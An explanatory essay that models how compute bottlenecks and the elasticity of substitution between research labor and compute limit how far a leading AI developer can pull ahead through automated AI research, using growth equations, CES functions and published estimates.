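# Bottlenecks that limit how far a leading AI developer can pull ahead

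## AI that improves AI, and how a lead is measured

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so the developer with the most capable AI (the leader) might improve faster than a developer trying to catch up (the follower), and a small lead might become a large one. But research also uses chips, experiments, data and physical tests. If more thinking cannot replace these inputs, they become bottlenecks, meaning that their scarcity limits output however much of the other inputs a developer adds. The leader's research speed then levels off, and its advantage may stop growing. The leader and follower can be single companies or blocs of companies, such as the American and Chinese industries.

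### How AI systems speed up AI research

*When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what to try). AI systems have progressed furthest in engineering. According to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, though it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

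People worry about a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. When the improvements are in software, a developer can put each new system to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the software loop could keep accelerating with compute and human researchers held fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

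Something like the early part of this loop is already visible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with AI assistance responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

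Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote the remark as typical of industry opinion. The argument is that the leader's better models add research effort, which produces still better models, while the follower works with weaker ones. But the follower goes through the same loop a little later, and may by then have copied some of the leader's methods. Whether the gap widens, and how far, depends on what research needs besides good models.

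### What AI research uses

Cognitive labor, written L, is research thinking, whether done by people or AI systems. To add the two together, economists count AI labor in researcher equivalents. Chan and colleagues do this for OpenAI, which has enough computing capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. Models working on research tasks for up to eight hours used about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the daily capacity by this number gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. This workforce is hypothetical, since the figure assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems.

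Adding up researchers also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a simple headcount implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI. Researcher equivalents are a convenient measure that works best when the AI can do the whole job.

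Compute, written K, is the computing capacity a developer can use. Training compute builds models, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. When a developer uses AI models as researchers, the chips that run them are unavailable for testing the ideas they produce. Outsiders know little about this trade-off, and compute allocation is one of three quantities that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside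 frontier labs* proposes for regular disclosure.

Data is the other input to a model's training. It includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts, and increasingly the results of a model's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Such results are easy to produce in mathematics and coding but may require a laboratory in biology.

All of this depends on chip factories, power supply and data centers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is very fast for heavy industry but slow compared with a software loop that doubles its output every few months.

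### The growth equation

Most of the literature describes progress in AI software with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute that a certain model requires, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give an example: between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labor with whatever else research requires, and θ is a constant that sets the units. (Other authors use other letters. Tadepalli has δ for θ, Chan and colleagues have E for R, and Whitfill and Wu write φ for 1−β.)

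The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With R fixed, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate if β = 1, but reduces it only to 71% of its former value if β = 0.5. β is likely to be positive because developers can find each idea only once, and they have already used up some easy ones. As examples, Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

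The exponent λ reflects the penalty for working in parallel. Ten researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results, so they accomplish less than one researcher working ten times as fast. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at λ = 0.5 a fourfold increase in effort only doubles the speed of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort over one year is equivalent to a speedup of around 30 times, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74.

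The returns to research are r = λ/β. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort is proportional to A because doubling efficiency doubles the AI work the same chips can do. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ exceeds β (r > 1) and slows down if λ is below β (r < 1).

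If, for illustration, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5 and each doubling of A takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first takes seven and a half months, the whole infinite series of doublings takes about four years. If β is instead 1, r falls to 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows even though AI does all the work. Nobody thinks the infinite series is literally possible. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that r must drop below 1 as progress nears physical limits. Published estimates of r today have uncertainty ranges that include values both above and below 1.

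### When one input can replace another

That calculation assumed that research effort rises in step with A. This holds only if research requires nothing but thinking, or if extra thinking can replace every other input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another.

Suppose each oven in a bakery needs exactly one baker, and a baker without an oven can produce nothing. A tenth baker in a shop with nine ovens then adds no bread. Economists call this fixed proportions, and σ is zero. At the other extreme, the bakery can always replace a kilo of butter from one dairy with a kilo from another that is equally good, so the two butters are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite. Real bakers and ovens fall between these extremes. Extra staff can pack an oven more tightly, burn fewer loaves and keep it running through the night, but each improvement adds less bread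 than the one before.

The exact definition refers to prices. If bakers' wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of ovens, a bakery that minimizes its costs will raise its number of ovens per baker by σ percent. A doubling of relative wages thus leads to 41% more ovens per baker when σ is 0.5, and to four times as many when σ is 2. (An elasticity without "of substitution" is a simpler thing, the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input. The exponent λ is an elasticity of that kind.)

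If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the inputs are complements, and increasing one while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1, because the inputs are then good substitutes. The usual formula for this calculation is a CES function, which keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive labor can substitute for experimental compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu give the intuition for each side. More thinking could replace experiments, because good researchers design tests carefully, choose the promising ones and learn a lot from small trials. Or it might not, because someone eventually has to test an idea at scale, and more thinking doesn't reduce the compute that test needs.

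Even in the borderline case of σ = 1, accelerating AI progress takes a disproportionate increase in labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the increase needed for the doubled pace at Anthropic. Overall capability depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If only algorithmic efficiency speeds up, it has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra assumes that σ = 1 and that labor and experimental compute are equally important. Research effort then rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine. If σ were below 1, the same acceleration would take even more labor, and beyond a certain speedup no amount of labor would be enough.

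### Three ways to measure a lead

The capability ratio is the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's. At a ratio of 1.7, the follower needs 1.7 times as much training compute as the leader to build the same model. If the leader also has more training compute, multiplying the capability ratio by the compute ratio κ (the leader's compute divided by the follower's) gives the ratio of their effective compute.

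News reports usually give a lead as a lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, rather than as a capability ratio. Converting a lag into a ratio requires knowing the speed of progress. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a lag of τ years is a capability ratio of g^τ. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year as their working figure, so a six-month lag is a ratio of 3^0.5, or about 1.7.

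The remaining measure is distance on a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues find that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. If efficiency and compute count equally, a capability ratio of 1.7 is a distance of 3.6 points. Because the scale is logarithmic, equal distances represent equal ratios, and a distance that looks modest on a chart can represent a large multiple of compute. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies about 12 times the effective compute.

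How large a gap a six-month lag represents depends on the assumed growth rate. Besides the yearly tripling, Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate of tenfold yearly gains across all stages of training, and growth in training compute of four to five times a year.

| What grows in a year | Total yearly growth | Ratio at a six-month lag | Index distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples | 3 times | 1.7 | 3.6 points |
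| Efficiency grows tenfold | 10 times | 3.2 | 7.5 points |
| Efficiency triples and training compute quadruples | 12 times | 3.5 | 8.1 points |

Conversions from score gaps to time also go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score has risen 90% faster since April 2024. The same gap in scores that used to represent a year's lag now represents a little over six months.

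None of these numbers measures what a developer can do with its lead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no index of AI capability has units of constant meaning, as the Celsius scale does, so a one-point gain might be trivial at one level and transformative at another. Measured efficiency also depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so a follower short of compute may gain less from the leader's methods than the ratio suggests.

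Outsiders can also mismeasure a lead because they see only some of the data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That record would not show a lead in the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies also keep stronger models in house than the ones they sell, so a gap between released models partly reflects different release schedules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only when the chart includes its internal models.

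The capability ratio is the most useful of the three measures when progress is accelerating, because a lag can stay short while the ratio becomes very large. If efficiency grew a thousandfold in a year at a steady rate, a leader six months ahead would be about 32 times as efficient as its follower. In the growth equation, if research effort is proportional to A and r is above 1, the leader's efficiency approaches infinity at a definite date while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio grows without limit. A scarce input that holds down research effort would prevent this, and the ratio might then settle at a finite value.

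Even if the ratio does settle at a finite value, a lead of that size may still be unsafe. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. The growth equation does not show whether a ratio of 3, or 30, would be enough for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for complete world domination.

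## How one scarce input limits research speed

The CES function combines experimental compute, K, and cognitive labor, L, into the research effort, R, of the growth equation:

R = [s · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K and L are multiples of today's amounts, so K, L and R all equal 1 today. The compute weight s lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 the two inputs are equally important. In these units, 1% more compute raises research effort by s percent. If a developer minimizes its costs in a competitive market, s is also the share of its research spending that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, with a central value of 0.67.

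The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is R = K^s · L^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

### Deriving the limit

Hold K at 1 and let L grow. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor increases. Only s remains inside the brackets, and research effort approaches

m = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

If s and σ are both 0.5 and compute stays at today's level, the CES function simplifies to R = 2L/(1+L). Nine times today's labor then gives 1.8 times today's research effort, and 99 times gives 1.98. More labor can bring research effort closer to twice today's level but never all the way there, and this ceiling is the research speed limit. The limit is proportional to compute, so a developer that doubles its chips doubles its limit.

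The figures below are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements of AI research.

| σ | Limit m if s = 0.5 | Limit m if s = 2/3 | Effort from 1,000 times today's labor (s = 0.5) | Labor needed for 90% of the limit (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 times today's |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.5 | about 1,300 times |
| 0.9 | 512 | 38 | 17 | about 2 × 10^17 times |

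The limit rises very steeply as σ nears 1. At σ = 0.95 and s = 0.5, it exceeds 500,000. A small error in σ therefore changes the limit enormously, but has much less effect on what a developer could achieve with a realistic amount of labor. At σ = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labor leaves research far below its limit of 512, but still gives only about half the 32-fold increase in effort that the Cobb-Douglas function would give.

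m is a multiple of effort, and because of the penalty for working in parallel, progress speeds up by less. At λ = 0.75, five times the effort means 3.3 times the speed.

### When progress becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function into the growth equation and worked out when algorithmic efficiency would grow explosively. They assume an AI that can replace human researchers perfectly, and they hold everything except algorithmic efficiency fixed. Cognitive labor is then the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the developer's inference compute can run. Since the number of copies rises in proportion to A, labor eventually does too. In the notation used here, their conditions for explosive growth are:

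- σ below 1: β < 0
- σ equal to 1: (1−s)λ > β
- σ above 1: λ > β

When σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed m however many copies the developer runs. With effort near that limit, growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier (a negative β). But then a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

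At σ = 1, effort has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly than labor. Doubling labor multiplies effort by 2^(1−s), so the returns to research, r, must exceed 1/(1−s) instead of 1. The threshold is 2 if s is 0.5 and 3 if s is two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill estimate r in several areas of AI software. Their central estimates exceed 1 when they measure research effort by published papers, but all their estimates fall below 1 once they divide by three to account for compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also assumes Cobb-Douglas research progress.

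If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute so well that effort eventually rises in proportion to labor. The condition then no longer depends on the fixed stock of chips and reduces to comparing λ with β, or r > 1.

Under these conditions, any σ below 1 rules out an explosion in the long run. But with σ at 0.95, progress could look explosive for a long time before the limit had much effect, and other obstacles might well stop it earlier. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, from the same data, fall on opposite sides of 1.

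### Why efficiency keeps rising

A limit on research speed does not stop algorithmic efficiency from rising. Suppose effort has reached m and stays there. If β is positive, the solution of the growth equation is

A = (1 + β · g · m^λ · t)^(1/β)

where g is today's growth rate, A is 1 today and t is time in years. Efficiency grows without bound, as a power of time. With β = 0.5 it eventually grows as the square of time, and with β = 1 it grows in a straight line.

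Suppose efficiency is tripling each year today, so g is about 1.1, and that λ is 0.75, β is 0.5, s is 0.5 and σ is 0.7. If a developer suddenly had unlimited cognitive labor but never got another chip, efficiency would be 8 times today's level after one year, 22 times after two, 105 times after five and 380 times after ten. Steady tripling would give 3, 9, 243 and 59,049 times over the same periods. The developer would be far ahead at first but would fall behind the old trend during the fourth year, because that trend relies on compute and staff that grow every year.

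So even a low speed limit allows a large burst of progress. The physical limits of computation, which the CES function does not include, determine whether efficiency also has a maximum.

### The estimate from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses the limit to argue that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. Because there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, it uses the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American factories, which is about 0.7. It argues that at that value an explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency."

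Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that defends the possibility of an explosion, describes the origin of the "order of magnitude" as unclear. One way to derive it is to calculate when growth stops accelerating. Suppose that AI does all the thinking, so that L rises in step with A, and that s is 0.5. Each doubling of labor then raises effort by a smaller percentage than the one before, and acceleration ends once the gain no longer makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If r is 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, acceleration ends after a fivefold rise in efficiency when σ is 0.7, but only after a 512-fold rise when σ is 0.9. Epoch AI's conclusion is thus reasonable if σ is 0.7, but it depends heavily on that value.

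The number comes from Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), which found that the elasticity had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline. Oberfield and Raval compared factories in places with different local wages to see how much more capital per worker each plant used where labor was expensive. The elasticity within plants was only 0.3 to 0.5. But when wages rise, plants that use a lot of capital also gain customers from plants that use a lot of labor, which accounts for roughly a third of all substitution. If AI research resembled manufacturing and s were 0.5, the 2021 range would put m between 2 and 5.

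There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. Forethought points out that the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labor by several orders of magnitude. Oberfield and Raval note that their elasticity describes, to a first approximation, the response to a change in relative prices, and they do not derive a production function for manufacturing as a whole. An elasticity of 0.7 near today's mix of inputs doesn't establish a ceiling at a mix that no factory has tried.

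The manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers have options that factories lack, such as testing an idea on a much smaller model. With abundant labor, a developer could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and optimize every part of its software. After discussing such options with AI researchers, Forethought's author considers a speed limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A limit of about 30 corresponds to σ = 0.83, so the author thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is an informed judgment about what researchers could do, since nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited labor.

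*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to reach a similar view. It argues that anyone who expects much less progress from an AI company with far fewer researchers and much less time, but the same total compute, should also expect correspondingly more from a huge, fast automated workforce. The CES function does not have this symmetry. At σ = 0.7 and s = 0.5, cutting labor to a thousandth would slow research by a factor of about 220, while multiplying it by a thousand would speed research up by a factor of only 4.5. Someone who believes in low limits can accept this asymmetry, because developers presumably buy labor and compute in proportions that leave neither idle. But their view then requires the benefits of extra labor to drop off sharply just above the amount companies employ now.

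Forethought errs in the other direction when it says that values of σ from 0.83 to 1 make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies effort by 10 at σ = 0.83 and by 32 at σ = 1, already a threefold difference. The note gives a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion that multiplies effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. With the illustrative values of λ, β, s and g above, this would require a σ of at least 0.92, even with unlimited labor from the first day.

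Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is low-quality and cannot rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. It also notes that earlier automation of programming and laboratory work did not dramatically speed up science. That observation now looks weaker for AI itself because METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, although a doubling is still within the limit that σ = 0.7 implies. The manufacturing figure is a reason to take complementarity seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular speed limit.

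### Short run and long run

The elasticity may also depend on how much time a developer has to adjust. A company that suddenly acquires a million AI researchers will at first use them in a research process designed for a few thousand people with plenty of compute each. Later it can find methods that suit its new mix of inputs.

Charles Jones offers a theory of why this matters in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. Each known production technique may allow little substitution between inputs, but over time people discover other techniques and can switch among them. The long-run production function describes what the best available technique achieves at each mix of inputs. Jones shows that this function is Cobb-Douglas if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which exceptionally good ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. In that case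 σ is 1 in the long run, even if it is much lower at first, and the scarce input puts no ceiling on research speed.

A human industry may take decades to reorganize around a scarce input. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. They might redesign the software and the division of labor that quickly, but they would also have to test whether the new way of doing research works. If those tests need a lot of compute, scarce compute also slows the search for ways to work around the shortage.

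The factory data support the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. Following individual plants over time, Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. With s at 0.5, that increase raises the limit only from 1.2 to 1.4. In their model, the new technologies that firms develop in response to changed prices move an elasticity below 1 closer to 1 but never past it.

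σ may also change as the mix of inputs changes, although the CES function assumes it is constant. A developer with vast amounts of labor could move to research that needs less compute, which would raise σ as labor grows. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model in which better coding matters less and less as experimental compute runs short, leaves out this shift. One of its creators expects faster progress than the model predicts, partly for this reason. But σ could fall if researchers soon exhaust the easy ways of saving compute. Progress might then accelerate for a while and level off after σ drops below 1.

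With a fixed stock of hardware, AI systems can't make up for scarce compute by simulating experiments in their own reasoning. Forethought mentions that enough AI systems could, in principle, simulate any experiment this way by working through a neural network's arithmetic. But those systems also run on chips, and they would use vastly more computation than the experiment itself.

### Letting better algorithms stretch the compute

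The CES function is static, in that it turns today's inputs into today's effort. A software intelligence explosion depends on what accumulates, and better algorithms may make a fixed stock of chips more productive as well as the researchers. An alternative model without the CES function includes both effects:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · (A^a · K)^p · (A^b · L)^q

The exponents p and q measure how strongly progress responds to compute and to labor. The parameter a measures how far algorithmic improvements stretch the experimental compute, and b measures how much they improve the AI researchers. If all the researchers are AI systems and physical compute is fixed, K and L are constants, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ap+bq−β). Progress becomes explosive if ap + bq exceeds β. The parameter b is the least certain because there is little historical evidence for estimating it, since in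 most fields a discovery doesn't make the researchers themselves more capable.

This model has no speed limit, but only because it makes the Cobb-Douglas assumption again by multiplying powers of the two inputs. Its new term, a, can also go into a CES function. Suppose a doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run. Both inputs then rise in proportion to A, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion becomes λ > β even when labor and experiments are strong complements.

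Forethought argues against treating compute as a fixed input, because research depends on experiments and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given capability. Whitfill and Wu consider a case in which this argument fails. If researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training run, the number of experiments they can run depends on the ratio of experimental compute to training compute. Better algorithms make both more productive by the same factor, so the number of experiments stays the same and compute still limits research speed.

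## How the gap evolves when both developers face the same limits

A research speed limit holds back both the leader and the follower. Since the limit is proportional to compute, the leader's limit is only κ times the follower's, where κ is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. This section uses that ratio and the standard growth equation to calculate how far apart the two end up. The calculation does not come from a published paper.

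Suppose both developers have the same λ, β, s and σ, with β positive, and AI systems do the research at both. Each has a fixed stock of chips and splits it the same way between training, experiments and running AI researchers. The follower has to rediscover every method itself. This last assumption exaggerates the gap, since in reality methods spread between developers.

### The long-run ratio

If σ is below 1 and labor keeps growing while compute does not, each developer's effort approaches a fixed multiple of its compute. The leader's effort then approaches κ times the follower's.

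Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by β · A^(β−1) gives

d(A^β)/dt = β · θ · R^λ

Once effort R is constant, the right side is constant too, so A^β rises in a straight line. The leader's line is κ^λ times as steep as the follower's. Any head start in A^β is a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as both lines rise. The ratio of the two values of A^β therefore tends to κ^λ, and the capability ratio tends to

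κ^(λ/β) = κ^r

With four times the compute and r = 0.8, the leader ends up about three times as efficient as the follower. The formula does not include the size of the head start, so if the two have equal compute, their efficiency ratio tends to 1 even if one started ten years earlier. If the early leader has only half the follower's compute, the follower overtakes it and, at r = 1.2, ends up 2.3 times as efficient.

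Head starts fade because ideas get harder to find. The leader has already used up more of the easy ones, so the same effort gives it a smaller percentage gain than it gives the follower.

### The ratio without a cap on effort

At σ = 1, better algorithms keep raising research effort. The number of AI researchers is proportional to A · K, so effort is proportional to K · A^(1−s). Substituting this into the growth equation effectively lowers β by (1−s)λ. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the ratio tends to κ^(r/(1−(1−s)r)), provided r is below 1/(1−s).

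If σ is above 1, effort eventually rises in proportion to A · K, which lowers β further, to β − λ. The ratio then tends to κ^(r/(1−r)) if r is below 1. If r is above 1, both developers are on explosive paths, and the ratio diverges on the date when the leader's efficiency would become infinite.

The table gives the long-run ratios for a leader with four times the follower's compute, with s at two-thirds.

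| σ | Exponent of κ | Ratio if r = 0.8 | Ratio if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | r | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Equal to 1 | r/(1−(1−s)r) | 4.5 | 16 |
| Above 1 | r/(1−r) | 256 | diverges |

The ratio can be finite even if compute and labor are not complements. At r = 0.8 it is finite in every row, because ideas getting harder to find is enough to stop it growing. But how big the ratio is depends largely on how complementary compute and labor are.

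The value of σ also determines how much the uncertainty about r matters. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the capped ratio only from 3 to 5.3. With σ above 1, raising r from 0.8 to just 0.9 increases the ratio from 256 to about 260,000. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the bottom row is nearly useless for forecasting.

The large ratios also take a long time to reach. Suppose the developers start level, λ is 0.75, effort is proportional to A · K from the beginning, and the follower's efficiency initially triples each year. At r = 0.8, the ratio would then take about 21 years to reach 128, half of its final value of 256. AI developers are unlikely to go that long without buying more chips, so the final value is mostly useful as a sign that the gap would keep widening throughout any realistic planning period.

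### What counts as an experiment

The capped result assumes that better algorithms do not allow more experiments on the same compute. If they increase the number of experiments by the same factor as the number of AI researchers, effort is proportional to A · K, and the bottom row of the table applies even when researchers and compute are strong complements.

The gap is instead smaller than κ^r if researchers must test ideas near the scale of the largest training run, a case that Whitfill and Wu raise. Suppose the leader has four times as many chips as the follower and splits them the same way. It has four times the research compute, but each of its experiments is also four times as large, so it can run no more experiments than the follower. If σ is below 1, the capability ratio then tends to 1 regardless of κ.

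With κ = 4 and r = 0.8, the long-run ratio is therefore 1, 3 or 256, depending on what researchers have to test and at what scale. Where the ratio is 1, the leader could do better by training smaller models than its chips allow and using the freed compute for experiments, but it would give up some of its advantage in training compute.

### Adding training compute

The leader also has κ times as much compute for training, so in the capped case the ratio of effective compute tends to κ^(1+r). For κ = 4, this is 12 at r = 0.8 and 21 at r = 1.2. At σ = 1, the ratios are 18 and 64. If experiments have to be near frontier scale, the ratio is 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that multiplying the two factors oversimplifies, because it treats an algorithmic improvement as equally valuable at every scale.

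A ratio of 12, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, would persist indefinitely in the capped case. Users may or may not still notice it, because the same ratio can appear as a vanishing gap on one measure and a growing gap on another.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, studied a more extreme case, in which frontier developers increase their training spending exponentially while others stay on a fixed budget. The ratio of effective compute then grows forever. They proved that the performance gap still shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. On a measure without an upper bound, and given reasonably regular growth, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

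They also estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a follower with a twelfth of the leader's effective compute makes about 1.5 times as many errors. If the leader fails a test 1% of the time, the follower fails it 1.5% of the time, a difference that hardly matters to someone who checks the work anyway. It matters more for an agent working alone on a long task, where one uncorrected error can ruin the result. The length of task an agent can complete has no upper bound, and Fogelson and colleagues class it among the measures that rise as a power of compute. If both developers' effective compute grows while the ratio between them stays constant, the difference in task length, measured in hours, grows too.

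### When compute grows

In practice, developers' chip stocks change over time. Suppose both developers' compute grows at the same steady rate, so that κ stays constant. In the capped case, A^β then rises exponentially for both, but the leader's still rises κ^λ times as fast, so the capability ratio again tends to κ^r. A head start fades sooner than with fixed compute because it adds only a fixed amount to A^β, which now grows exponentially.

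With fixed compute, the capability ratio settles but the lag keeps growing. At κ = 4 and λ = 0.75, the follower needs 2.8 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, so after ten years it is about six and a half years behind. With growing compute, the lag settles at ln κ/g_K, the time the follower's compute takes to grow κ-fold at growth rate g_K. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI computing capacity does, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips ends up 14 months behind.

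If the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's, the capability ratio keeps growing. For example, if the leader's compute quadruples each year and the follower's triples, their compute ratio κ grows by a third each year. At r = 1.2, the capability ratio then eventually grows by about 41% a year and the effective-compute ratio by 88%. A leader could sustain faster compute growth by spending the profits from its better models on chips. A cap on research effort therefore keeps the long-run gap finite only if something also stops the compute ratio from growing.

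Growing compute also makes an existing gap easier to close. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that might agree to pause AI development. It distinguishes the follower's lag from its catch-up time, which is how long it would take to draw level if the leader stopped. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. If both pause while their compute keeps doubling every six months, the gap in capability does not change, but the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A follower that had the leader's compute from the start, but was still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months. Diffusion, which supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress in the scenario, shortens these times. The times come from assumed parameters, not measurements of any country's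 program.

### The same lag on different growth paths

If two developers have equal, fixed compute and share no ideas, the follower repeats the leader's progress after a constant lag. The ratio of their capabilities can still grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on how capability grows over time. The table compares three growth paths on which the follower stays six months behind.

| Growth path | When it occurs | Capability ratio at a six-month lag |
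|---|---|---|
| Power law (A rises as a power of time) | Capped effort, fixed compute | Shrinks: 2.2 one year after the leader automates its research, 1.5 after two years, 1.1 after ten |
| Exponential (A triples each year) | Capped effort, steadily growing compute | Constant at 1.7 |
| Hyperbolic (A goes to infinity at a definite date) | σ above 1 and r above 1 | Explodes: 2.4 when the leader is two years from that date, 5 at one year, 16 at six months, 2,400 at one month |

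The first row uses the example from the discussion of the research speed limit, in which λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and unlimited labor raises research effort fivefold. The last row uses the same λ and β without a cap, so that r is 1.5. (On the exponential path the lag stays fixed only if the leader has more compute. With equal compute, the follower would catch up.)

Economists find the same pattern in whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, an eightfold difference in output stays eightfold. If growth accelerates as output rises, and the countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology, the larger country grows faster and its share of world output approaches 100%.

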